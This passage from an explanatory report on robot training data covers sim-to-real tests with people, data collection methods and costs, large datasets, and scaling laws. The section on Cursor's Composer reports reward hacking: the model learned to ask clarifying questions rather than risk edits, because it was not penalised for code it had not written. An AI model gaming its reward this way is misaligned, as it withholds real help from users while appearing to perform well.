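Comparisons are harder when a robot touches someone, because both the person's body and mind differ from the simulated ones. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies entirely in simulation to wipe a person's back and legs and to scratch a forearm. Each policy learned from 1,000 simulated demonstrations on 100 bodies, and the team tested the policies on 12 volunteers. *MATE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned a bottle relay in simulation with another humanoid as its partner. In the physical test, a person put down the bottle for the robot to carry onward.

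| Task | With simulated partner | With real person | Trials with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping back and legs | 86% | 80% | 24 |
| Scratching a forearm | 92% | 79% | 24 |
| Scratching, with the arm moving once | 92% | 63% | 24 |
| Bottle relay | 90% | 70% | 10 |

The first three rows give the average share of target spots that the robot reached, and the last gives the share of successful trials. The relay results differ by only two trials out of ten, and that difference could come from the physical robot as easily as from the person. In the wiping and scratching tests, a simulated target counted when the tool passed within two centimetres, while the physical robot had to touch a marker or pull off a velcro square.

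The effect of movement is more informative because the trials being compared were scored in the same way. The policy did just as well when the simulated arm moved as when it stayed still, but it lost 16 percentage points when volunteers moved their arms. The simulated arms moved by two or three centimetres, while the volunteers chose how far to move, and nobody had moved in the training data. The researchers suggest adding moving people to the training simulation, which might close part of the gap. All 12 volunteers were between 18 and 35, whereas many people who need help with bathing are much older or less mobile.

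Other tests found smaller differences. In *COOPERA* (2025), six people replaced the language model playing the resident of a simulated household, and the assistant's success rate stayed about the same. No physical robot was present, so the participants had no reason to be wary of one. *Cognition to Control* (2026) describes robots that practised carrying loads with simulated partners and then carried them with a person. Both training methods used simulated partners, but one succeeded in 14 of 15 trials and the other in nine, so the choice of method mattered a great deal.

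*Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) tested whether eight people could tell a robot trained on synthetic hand movements from one trained on recorded ones. The thesis concludes that the two perform similarly, but participants identified the robot correctly in 60 of 80 handovers, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. Some could tell by the arm's direction of approach, a difference that does not necessarily make a handover worse.

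These tests are too small to show how far simulated partners can replace real ones, and they involve brief encounters with cooperative volunteers. Simulated partners also take work to produce. *HRIBench* (2026), a test of human-robot collaboration, kept only 786 of 2,000 generated interactions after automatic and manual checks.

### Training on the people who use a product

A software company with many users can run live experiments all day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how programmers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

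1. The current version of Composer works for real users, and the editor records their responses.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.
4. The company tests the new version for unexpected failures and releases it if the results are good.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so twenty rounds would take just over four days. Almost all the data is on-policy, and it comes from people used to a recent version, so it stays current. Jackson and colleagues consider a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer.

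In a comparison on live users, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor, the company that makes Composer, reported these figures without margins of error. Composer still exploited its reward with live users. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

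Cursor does not say how many people supplied the data, so user numbers cannot be compared directly, but the difference in volume is enormous. The bathing and scratching study collected 96 physical trials in total. At ten useful tokens a second, the rough rate assumed in the earlier estimate for a robot fleet, about 5,600 robots would have to interact with people nonstop for five hours to record one billion tokens. This gives only a sense of scale, because a token of robot data is not equivalent to a token of code.

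Even recordings of people dealing with one another are scarce in robotics. In the CNN report *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang quotes an executive at Micro1, a company that pays people to film housework: "We haven't even gotten to human interactions."

### Safety, consent and bystanders

A robot that makes a bad movement near someone's face can injure them, whereas a programmer can delete a bad edit. Developers therefore have to restrict experiments around people, so the policy gets little training in the unusual situations where predicting people's reactions matters most. The founder of another data company told Yang that a robot tidying a playroom might mistake a baby for a doll. He said testing with babies was a long way off, though his company had started testing with dogs.

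The need for informed consent limits what researchers can observe. Volunteers know that a robot is about to approach them. A visitor who unexpectedly meets one in a hallway may react quite differently, but researchers cannot ask for that visitor's consent beforehand without spoiling the surprise.

Filming in homes also raises a consent problem, because a worker who films their own kitchen cannot consent for a flatmate or a guest who walks in. Tech Times reports that the delivery company DoorDash pays couriers to film chores at home and record their voices, for its own AI models and those of unnamed partners. According to the article, DoorDash had not published its consent policy, how long it keeps the footage, or what rights the couriers retain. It did not offer the app in California, Colorado, New York City or Seattle, which the article attributes to stricter privacy laws there. This second-hand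 account covers only one programme and does not show how robot makers in general treat the people they record.

A company collecting video of housework can blur a bystander's face or cut them out and still keep the hands washing the dishes. Doing the same to video meant to teach a robot to deal with people would remove the bystander's reaction, which is the data the robot needs. The simulator built from city walks avoids some of this conflict with privacy by reducing each pedestrian to a position and a velocity. That is enough for walking past someone, but a robot handing over a cup also needs to see where the person is looking and whether their fingers have closed around it.

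## How much real-world robot data is there, and how is it collected?

The largest open collection of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, contains 3,553 hours, about what one full-time employee works in two years. Two companies claim to hold more than a hundred times as much data, but people recorded it without a robot. A dataset's size is hard to interpret without knowing how the data was collected, because the cheaper methods leave out more of what a robot needs to learn.

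### Teleoperation

An operator can steer a robot by moving a matching pair of arms that the robot copies, or by wearing a virtual-reality headset or a motion-capture suit, according to *EgoLive* (2026), a paper presenting a large collection of first-person video. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) says in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that each attempt yields a few minutes of video, often from several angles, along with the position of every motor throughout. Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, describes RH20T, a set of over 110,000 robot recordings that also include force, touch and sound, for tasks such as cutting vegetables and plugging in USB cables.

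The main advantage of teleoperation is that the robot can make the recorded movements. If the policy runs on the same type of robot, there is almost no *embodiment gap*, the mismatch between the body that produced the data and the robot that must use it. But the movements are often poor, because operators lack a sense of touch, may not see the object well, and have to work with a delay in the robot's response. The robotics company Generalist says this makes teleoperated data slower and less fluid than ordinary human movement, though it collects data in another way and so has a commercial reason to say this.

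Teleoperation is also expensive. A low-cost station with two pairs of arms costs about $20,000 (Ma, Bi and colleagues, *HumanScale*, 2026), and the equipment for one operator costs over $50,000 when it includes industrial arms (*AoE*, 2026). Teleoperation can also require a second person. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), it took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, so the robot was performing the task less than half the time.

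The best public figures on the cost per hour come from China. The Economist's *China is spending big on training thousands of expensive but dim humanoid robots* cites an HSBC analyst who estimates that this form of training costs 500 to 700 yuan (about $75 to $105) an hour. At a centre in Wuhan, a robot that practises pouring coffee for eight hours produces three hours of useful data. Most of the rest contains mistakes that engineers do not want robots to copy. The article leaves unclear whether HSBC's figure is for an hour of recording or an hour of useful data. If it is for recording, an hour of useful data would cost roughly $200 to $280 at the Wuhan centre's ratio.

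Collecting data in varied settings takes more work because somebody has to move the robot. For DROID, a dataset intended to get robots out of the laboratory, 50 people on three continents collected data in 564 different scenes, including graduate students' homes. One researcher spent much of the project driving robots around in rented vans. After 12 months they had 350 hours of data, an average of seven hours per person.

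### Handheld capture

In *handheld capture*, a person does the task with a gripper or glove fitted with sensors, so recording requires no robot. A common design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a gripper with a camera attached. It records the view from the hand, the gripper's path and how far the gripper opens, but not the joint angles or motor commands a robot arm would need to follow that path. A person can also lean over a counter or twist their wrist in ways that a fixed arm cannot follow.

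The embodiment gap is moderate, because the device that touches the object resembles the robot's gripper but a person moves it. *EgoLive* points out that such devices usually suit particular robots and work less well for others. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the electronics company Xiaomi, gives an idea of how much robot data is needed to close the gap. Xiaomi pretrained a policy on over 100,000 hours of handheld UMI recordings from homes, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. It then trained the policy on about 10,000 hours of other data, including 7,200 hours from its own robots, to adapt it to robot arms and to instructions in everyday language. This amounts to about one hour of Xiaomi's own robot data for every 14 hours of handheld data.

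Handheld equipment costs $300 to $800 per person, according to *AoE*. Companies in China offer UMI collectors around 20 yuan (about $3) an hour, The Standard reports in *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. HSBC's estimate for the training centres is 25 to 35 times that wage, but it covers more than wages. A company that hires UMI collectors must also pay for the devices and for people or software to check and label the recordings.

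*HumanoidUMI* (2026) compared its own handheld system with a teleoperation system called TWIST2, counting only the valid demonstrations that each of two operators recorded in ten minutes. The handheld system produced about 2.2 times as many on two tasks in which the robot stays in place. The difference was far larger on a task that involved walking to deliver coffee, where a novice with ten minutes of instruction recorded 61 valid demonstrations with the handheld system and one by teleoperation. Two operators are too few for a reliable ratio, but the walking result is hard to attribute to chance. Comparable figures for commercial handheld data are scarce.

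### Egocentric video

*Egocentric video* is first-person video of someone at work, usually from a head-mounted camera. It shows the hands, the objects and the room, though objects such as cups and drawers often hide the fingertips. Like other video, it lacks force readings and motor commands. To supply the missing actions, software has to estimate the hand's pose in each frame and convert it into robot gripper movements. Any error in the estimate carries over into the actions the policy learns to copy.

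Egocentric video has the largest embodiment gap of the three methods. Human hands have five fingers, soft skin and a sense of touch, and most robot grippers have none of these. For robots with humanlike hands, however, video has an advantage over a handheld gripper because it records how people naturally use all their fingers. Ma and colleagues recommend pretraining on a great deal of egocentric video, then training on a smaller amount of data from the target robot.

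The system that *AoE* describes uses a phone the worker already owns and a mount that costs under $20. An analyst told Yang that wages range from $5 to $20 an hour depending on the country. The founder of Objectways, a company that collects and labels such video, told her that only about half of the footage it receives is usable. If that holds elsewhere, a usable hour costs $10 to $40 in wages.

People also complete tasks faster with their own hands than by teleoperating a robot. In the comparison that measured 14 minutes of teleoperated demonstrations per person-hour, one person could record about 45 minutes of video in an hour. The gap in completed attempts was larger, at 214 per person-hour for video and 38 for teleoperation, because each attempt took about 13 seconds by hand and about 22 seconds by teleoperation.

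These savings have created an industry. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean any New York City apartment for free so that it could film its cleaners' work and sell the data to robotics companies. Micro1, a Californian company, has about 4,000 people in 71 countries filming their housework, with a minimum of ten hours a week each. By its own count, it receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot data comes to about 20,000 hours at most, which is roughly as much video as Micro1 receives in four days.

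Sources disagree about how useful an hour of egocentric video is. The Economist describes such video as far less useful than data from robots, because human and robotic limbs move differently, and says that people have to label each movement by hand. Labelling now looks like a less serious problem, since Xiaomi used a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to describe its 100,000 hours of handheld recordings in roughly two weeks. Ma and colleagues found that 5,000 hours of egocentric video prepared a policy better than 5,000 hours of robot data. They then trained both versions on robot demonstrations, so their result does not show that a robot can learn from video alone. Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers of a large shared robot dataset, told Davison that human data is "not a silver bullet" and that fine control will still take a large amount of robot data.

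### The largest datasets

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, a dataset that covers 195 tasks such as folding boxes and pulling credit cards out of wallets. They also mention using an internal collection of 7,000 hours during development, so even this unusually open project had twice as much data as it released.

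Private collections have grown much faster. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a policy trained on 270,000 hours of "real-world manipulation trajectories" and compared this total with the sizes of well-known robot datasets. When Generalist introduced the successor, GEN-1, in April 2026, it said that the base models of both had been trained on data from wearable devices on people, without any robot data. By then it had over half a million hours, an increase of at least 230,000 in about five months, which matches the 10,000 hours a week it had reported in November.

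The largest claimed total comes from Maniformer, a subsidiary of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. Maniformer says it has collected over one million hours of data without robots, according to Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*.

| Dataset | Date | Size | How collected | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 2024 | 350 hours | Teleoperation in 564 scenes | Yes |
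| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 hours; over 1 million trajectories | Pooled from 60 robot datasets, mostly from laboratories | Yes |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 hours; over 1 million trajectories | Teleoperation of 100 robots | Yes |
| ABC-130K | June 2026 | 3,553 hours; 134,806 episodes | Teleoperation of two-armed robots | Yes |
| Training data for π0 (Physical Intelligence) | 2024 | over 10,000 hours | Seven types of robot | No |
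| Training data for LingBot-VA | by June 2026 | about 20,000 hours | Real robots | Not listed as public |
| Scale AI's collection | 2025 | over 100,000 hours | Teleoperated and autonomous robots, perhaps other methods | No |
| Egocentric-100K | by June 2026 | 100,405 hours | Cameras on 14,228 factory workers | Yes |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | over 100,000 hours, plus 7,200 from robots | Handheld grippers | Xiaomi promises the model and code |
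| GEN-0 (Generalist) | November 2025 | 270,000 hours | Devices on people | No |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | April 2026 | over 500,000 hours | Devices on people | No |
| Maniformer's collection | September 2026 | over 1 million hours | Devices on people | Not stated |

Researchers can download the open datasets and count the hours. The private totals come from companies that sell robots, models or data, and outsiders cannot check them. Ma and colleagues, who compiled many of the figures for the open datasets, are academics and researchers at the chip maker Nvidia.

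Scale AI's total may include hours recorded without a robot. Davison reports that the company uses human operators and robots that collect data by themselves, and Understanding AI found it also experimenting with cameras, gloves and exoskeletons. Excluding Scale AI's data, the largest collection in the table that certainly comes from robots has about 20,000 hours, one-fiftieth of Maniformer's total.

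### China's training centres

China is the main place where governments pay for large-scale teleoperation. At the centres they fund, workers steer humanoid robots through mock cafés, pharmacies, shops and factory lines. In Wuhan, 70 trainers worked eight-hour shifts with 46 robots, according to Emirates 24/7's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race*. The Economist visited later and described up to 100 robots there.

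Counts of the centres vary. The Economist, citing the consultancy Interact Analysis, reports 53 centres in operation and 34 under construction or planned. The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work*, citing the same firm, reports 64 in operation at the end of April 2026 and at least 90 in all. The totals, 87 and at least 90, are close, so the two counts may differ mainly in which centres they treat as operating. In *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, Zhang (2026) cites a Chinese research academy's report of more than 70 in operation by the end of June and 46 on the way, but calls the statistics incomplete.

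About four-fifths of the centres have state backing. Local governments often buy the robots and sell the resulting data back to the companies that made them. A state-owned group owns 67% of the largest centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, and a robot maker owns the other 33%. The planned investment in that centre is 700 million yuan (about $104 million). Using a shared centre can spare a robot company a large expense. In Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026), the founder of a Hangzhou firm says that the training data for a single application used to cost tens of millions of yuan. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in presenting the policy as a success.

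Besides producing data, a centre creates demand for robots made nearby, The Economist notes. It reports that up to 70% of the humanoids China produced in the first half of 2026, around 13,000 machines, may have gone to these centres. If each robot produced three useful hours of data in one shift a day, 250 days a year, they would generate almost 10 million hours a year. At Wuhan's ratio of trainers to robots, this would take about 20,000 trainers. Yet Zhang reports an industry estimate that China's entire stock of compliant real-world interaction data is about 500,000 hours. Many of the robots have only just arrived, but the gap also suggests that a good number stand idle or produce data that does not meet the standard.

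Chinese companies are also collecting data from people, without using robots. The online retailer JD.com plans to pay 100,000 of its staff and 500,000 others to record their movements, with the goal of gathering 10 million hours within two years. That is an average of about 17 hours each if all 600,000 take part.

### Complaints about quality

Robot makers told Yicai Global that the data they buy is inconsistent. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, said collection centres lack the complexity of working factories and shops. In a mock shop, the shelves are tidy, the lighting stays the same and no customer walks between the robot and the till. Several companies have responded by setting up their own collection operations.

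The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which runs a centre with more than 150 robots, reports that over 95% of its data qualifies as high-quality. This may be consistent with the three useful hours out of eight in Wuhan, because the Beijing figure covers the nearly 30,000 hours delivered to clients, presumably after failed attempts were removed, while the Wuhan figure covers all the time the robot spends practising. Buyers comparing prices need to know which hours a supplier is counting.

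Open datasets have problems too. Allshire and colleagues say that Open X-Embodiment is hard to use because its quality varies widely and its descriptions of tasks and actions contain errors. DROID is cleaner, but most of its tasks are picking up an object and putting it down. These criticisms come from a team presenting a rival dataset, but anyone can check them against the data.

A larger concern is *data coverage*, the range of tasks, places and skills in a dataset. Ma and colleagues compared random samples of about two hours from 5,000 hours of robot data and 5,000 hours of egocentric video. The robots stayed within a small area around a fixed workstation and repeated the same scripted actions on the same objects. The video covered more rooms, objects and types of action, with smoother movements and fewer pauses. The team has an interest in this result, because it plans to publish its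 code alongside HumanNet, the video collection that did better. Still, the result is unsurprising, since robots are more expensive to move than cameras.

Puneet Jindal, co-founder of the data company Labellerr AI, told Yang that robotics laboratories are unsure what data they will need in a year. A company that spends heavily on recordings made with one type of gripper or camera could find that its next robot cannot easily use them.

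### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's estimate of how far robotics lags behind language has become a standard reference in this debate. He teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded two robotics companies, including Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, and convert them into the time that a person would need to read or view them all. The result is on the order of 100,000 years.
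2. Robots need a different type of data, which combines video with the robot's motor commands.
3. The largest such dataset that anyone had reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected together in less than a year.
4. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's training data would take about 100,000 years to collect.

The conversion in step 1 comes from a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg described the figure as the reading time for text alone. Either way, the figure is a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 17.5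 trillion tokens, half of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

One year has 8,766 hours, so 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. Newer collections make the gap look smaller than it did in 2025:

| Compared with | Size or rate | 877 million hours equals |
|---|---|---|
| All public robot data | about 20,000 hours | 44,000 times as much |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours | 3,200 times as much |
| Maniformer's collection | 1 million hours | 877 times as much |
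| Micro1's video collection | 160,000 hours a month | 457 years of collection |
| JD.com's plan | 10 million hours in two years | 175 years of collection |

Only the public robot data matches Goldberg's definition, because the other collections contain no motor commands, or almost none. By that definition, most of the apparent progress since 2025 does not count. He considers video unreliable for teaching precise movement because software cannot recover exact finger positions from a two-dimensional image.

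The estimate also assumes that collection never speeds up. If Micro1 doubled its output every year, it would reach 877 million hours within nine years. In the ninth year it would need about a million people, each filming 40 hours a month, as they do now. That is a huge workforce, but JD.com hopes to enlist 600,000 people.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Reading time is a poor measure of how much information a dataset contains. A person reading at 250 words a minute takes in about six tokens a second, but a robot's rate depends on how its tokens are counted. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* assumes ten useful tokens a second, which excludes most of each image as redundant, though it acknowledges that an image would take up at least hundreds of tokens. At that rate, GEN-0's 270,000 hours amount to about 10 billion tokens, one-thirtieth of GPT-3's training text. At ten images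 a second and 100 tokens per image, a rate 100 times higher, the same hours amount to nearly a trillion tokens, three times GPT-3's training text.

The choice of language model matters almost as much. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take about 1,700 years, or 15 million hours, to read. That is 56 times as many hours as GEN-0's data contains, and Micro1 could collect that many in less than eight years at its current rate. GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, but people found it useful, and a robot with comparably broad abilities would be a major advance.

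Hours of robot data also differ in value. By Goldberg's own account, Ambi Robotics has collected 22 years of data (about 193,000 hours) from machines that have sorted over 100 million packages, while the largest dataset of teleoperated demonstrations covers one year. But the machines do nearly the same thing every seven seconds, so nobody would expect their data to teach a robot to load a dishwasher. *HumanEgo* (2026) found that 30 minutes of egocentric video trained a better policy than 30 minutes of teleoperation did. Generalist also concluded from its own experiments that quality and diversity matter more than volume. An estimate that treats all hours as equal therefore can't be used to predict how long it will take to collect enough good data.

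The weakest step is the assumption that robots need as much data as language models. Nobody has shown this, and robots might need less. Xiaomi built its policy on a vision-language model that had already learned from pictures and text, so it did not have to learn what a cup is from robot data. A household robot also doesn't need most of what a chatbot is trained on about law or medieval history. In Goldberg's expert judgment, robots will need more data than language models because physical skills are more complex than language, but he offers no measurement to support this.

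Estimates of how much data is needed range from 10 million hours to billions. The Chinese brokerage GF Securities says that a practical model needs at least 10 million hours of interaction data, and that the world has less than 5% of this. Generalist alone claims to have more than 500,000 hours, which is 5% of 10 million, so the brokerage must be using an older total or excluding data collected without robots. The Economist cites an estimate of 100 million hours for a robot that can do a wide variety of daily tasks. A vice president at Micro1, which sells such data, told Yang that the number is "probably billions". None of the three articles explains how anyone arrived at these figures. At HSBC's rate for Chinese training centres, 10 million hours would cost about $0.7 billion to $1 billion, which a large technology company could afford alone, while a billion hours would cost $74 billion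 to $104 billion.

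## How much better do robots get as the data grows?

Any estimate of how much data robots need depends on how quickly extra data reduces their mistakes. Researchers usually describe this with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power used. The most common form is a power law:

$$\text{error} = a \times D^{-b}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of data, $a$ is the error when $D=1$, and the exponent $b$ sets how fast the error falls. To find the cost of halving the error, suppose that $D_1$ is today's dataset and $D_2$ is the one that would halve it. Then $a D_2^{-b} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a D_1^{-b}$, which gives

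$$\frac{D_2}{D_1} = 2^{1/b}.$$

If a robot's error rate is proportional to $D^{-b}$, where $D is the size of its training dataset, halving the error rate requires about 10 times as much data at $b=0.3$ and 1,024 times as much at $b=0.1$. For example, if a robot arm trained on 1,000 hours of data misplaces one plate in five, then at $b=0.3$ it would need about 10,000 hours to misplace one in ten and 100,000 hours to misplace one in twenty. At $b=0.1$, it would need about a million hours and a billion hours.

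Under a pure power law, the error falls towards zero as the data grows, but a real robot may have a limit that more data cannot remove, such as a camera that cannot detect the edge of a clear glass. Some researchers therefore add a constant $E$ to the formula, so that only the error above $E$ shrinks. If $E$ is 5% and $b$ is 0.3, going from 20% failures to 10% means cutting the removable part from 15 points to 5, which takes 39 times as much data, compared with 10 times without $E$.

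Exponents from different studies are hard to compare because $D$ may count hours, demonstrations or places, and the error may be the share of failed attempts or the distance between predicted and recorded movements.

### New places and objects count for more than repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most careful experiments on physical robots. The team, at Tsinghua University, used handheld grippers to record people pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task they collected 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, then with one object in each of 32 places, then with a different object in each of 32 places. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, places or object-place pairs, and tested each policy 40 times with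 objects or places absent from its training data. Over the whole project they recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 robot trials.

Human testers gave up to three points for each step of a task, and the team scaled the total to a maximum of 1. To limit bias, they mixed trials of different policies at random and gave each policy the same starting positions. The error in their power laws is the gap between the score and 1.

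| What increased from 1 to 32 | Task | Exponent $b$ | Increase needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pouring | 0.70 | 2.7 times |
| Objects | Mouse | 0.70 | 2.7 times |
| Places | Pouring | 0.84 | 2.3 times |
| Places | Mouse | 0.47 | 4.4 times |
| Places and objects together | Pouring | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
| Places and objects together | Mouse | 0.68 | 2.8 times |

Robots improve this steeply only when the new data comes from new places or new objects. Repeating the task in the same settings soon stopped helping. In one test, about 6,400 demonstrations were available from 16 places with four objects each, but scores levelled off once a policy had trained on 800 of them. With a different object in each place, scores levelled off at 50 demonstrations per place, which came to 400 for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

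The effect is clearest when the amount of data stays the same. Lin and colleagues' design allows a comparison between two sets of about 1,920 demonstrations, one from 16 places with one object in each and the other from four places with four objects in each. Robots trained on the 16-place set scored 0.74 on pouring and 0.70 on the mouse task, compared with 0.52 and 0.55 for the four-place set. Adding three more objects in each of the 16 places quadrupled the data, but the pouring score fell to 0.73 and the mouse score to 0.63.

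A likely reason is that demonstrations from one place share accidental features. If every recording of a dishwasher comes from the same kitchen, the rack always has the same colour and the light always comes from the left, so the policy can rely on both. More recordings from that kitchen don't change this. A recording from a kitchen with a different rack and lighting does, because the policy then has to use something that holds in both kitchens, such as the position of the slots.

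Lin and colleagues then tested their advice on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places in one afternoon. In eight new places with new objects, the robot folded the towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged the charger in 90%. With 40 trials per task, a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 96%.

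An afternoon's work was enough partly because the policy's visual network had already been trained on ordinary pictures. When the team trained the same network from scratch on the pouring data, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each policy also learned only one task. A general household robot needs to handle new tasks, but the researchers did not study how that ability grows with the number of tasks in the data, because they thought this would require recordings of thousands of tasks.

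The curves are uncertain because each is fitted to six points. Three of the six curves give a gap larger than 1 for a single place or pair, which would mean a score below zero. The team used one curve to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task, with new places and new objects, would require 1,191 pairs of places and objects, 37 times as many as it had, but did not test the prediction. Applying the same method to the team's curve for places alone gives about 13,000 places for the same score. It would be strange for a robot to need ten times as many places for a new room and a familiar mouse as for a new room and a new mouse. Small errors in the exponents probably explain much of the difference.

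With only six points, Lin and colleagues also could not estimate a limit $E$. A later experiment found signs of one. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, a project by Tsinghua and Xiaomi, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave policies a camera image with a box drawn around the object to handle. They recorded 1,600 demonstrations for each of four tasks, using 16 types of object in four places. Performance on new objects improved with the number of object types in training, but the gains shrank as performance approached an upper limit. The best collection strategy was again to add object types before demonstrations, and the resulting policy succeeded in about 85% of attempts in cluttered scenes.

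### Averages across many experiments

Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 327 papers for *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* and found that 13% tested how performance changed with data, model size or computing power. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment that had at least three points. Across the 131 curves for data, the average exponent was 0.276 and the median was 0.217. At the median, halving the failure rate takes 24 times as much data.

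The average combines very different results for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The mean exponent was 0.389 for tasks the policy had seen in training and 0.155 for unseen tasks, so halving the failures takes six times the data for seen tasks and 88 times for unseen ones. These averages come from only 15 and 27 curves, respectively, but a lower exponent for unseen tasks is plausible because extra recordings of one task help little with another. Lin and colleagues found much higher exponents for new places and objects, probably because they added new settings each time they added data and kept the task the same.

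Sartor and Thompson compare their figures with an exponent of 0.076 for language models and conclude that robots improve faster with scale, but the exponents measure different things. The robot figures describe the share of failed attempts, while the language figure describes the penalty for errors in predicting the next token, which can never fall to zero because most sentences could have continued in several ways. A small drop in that penalty can go with a large gain in what the model can do, so the exponents do not show which field gets more from its data.

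There are also statistical reasons for caution. In the typical experiment, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest. Sartor and Thompson report that power laws fitted the data far better than straight lines, with a median $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.93 against 0.60. But their power law has three adjustable numbers, one more than a straight line, and many experiments supplied just three points, which such a curve can often pass through whatever the true relationship is. The analysis also concentrates on the 87% of experiments with exponents between 0 and 1, which leaves out cases where more data did not help and some unusually steep ones.

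### The largest pretraining experiments

Companies have tested much larger datasets, mostly recorded without robots. They usually pretrain several copies of a policy on different amounts of data, then train every copy on the same smaller set of demonstrations for the target robot, so that any difference between the copies comes from pretraining.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nvidia, pretrained policies on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of egocentric video. Software translated the camera wearers' hand movements into those of a robot hand with 22 joints. The study then trained each policy on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, with 100 demonstrations for most tasks, and tested it on a physical robot. The tasks included separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for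 partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

The error in predicting hand movements fell along a different type of curve from a power law:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D.$$

The paper defines $D$ as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared differences. The formula makes sense if $D$ counts thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range of the experiment, or by about 0.002 with each doubling of the data.

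In Zheng and colleagues' results, each additional hour of video lowered the error less as the dataset grew. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours lowered it by as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, which took ten times as much additional video. Their statement that they see no evidence of diminishing returns is true only per doubling of the data.

Robot data remained essential in this experiment. The team also built a set of 344 tabletop tasks that people and robots had both performed in matching scenes, with about 50 hours from people and four hours from robots. A policy trained on both this set and the large video collection scored 0.88 at folding a shirt after training on one robot demonstration of folding and 100 human ones. Policies trained without the video collection, or without the matched set, failed at this. Four hours of robot data thus made 20,000 hours of video much more useful,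 although the team trained and tested on similar tabletop tasks.

Xiaomi ran a comparable experiment with handheld recordings. It lacked the computing power to test its full 100,000 hours, so it used about 20,000 and pretrained policies on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of those hours. After identical further training, the robots attempted four household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects. Without pretraining on movement, they succeeded in 26% of attempts. The success rate rose to 53% with an eighth of the hours, 69% with half and 75% with all of them.

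These results are close to a power law with an exponent $b$ of 0.3. A fall in failures from 47% to 25% as the data grows eightfold gives 0.30, and a power law through those two points gives 69% success at half the full amount of data, which matches Xiaomi's measurement. The same calculation for the rise in Zheng and colleagues' completion score gives 0.29. Both exponents are near Sartor and Thompson's average of 0.28. On this evidence, ten times the pretraining data roughly halves what robots get wrong, at least while they still fail often. But both calculations use very few points, and in both experiments the robot demonstrations stayed fixed while the other data grew.

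Generalist's experiment covers the most data, and GEN-0's announcement also gives the least detail. The company pretrained on different fractions of its 270,000 hours and then trained each policy on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. It reports that the error in predicting the next action follows a power law,

$$L(D) = (D_c/D)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ counts recorded action sequences and $D_c$ is a fitted constant. The text states no value for $\alpha$, so readers cannot work out from it how much data would halve the error. Generalist uses the formula to predict how well a policy would handle clothes after training on a billion sequences.

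The company also compared policies on physical robots without telling the evaluators which was which. More pretraining raised success rates when each policy had 5.6 hours of data from the target tasks. The best policies reached 99% in certain cases, but they had used the whole pretraining set and more than 550 hours of target-task data, about a hundred times as much as in the 5.6-hour test. This reliance on task data is at odds with the claim in the company's announcement that robotics is "no longer limited by data".

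### Models that are too small, and recordings used too often

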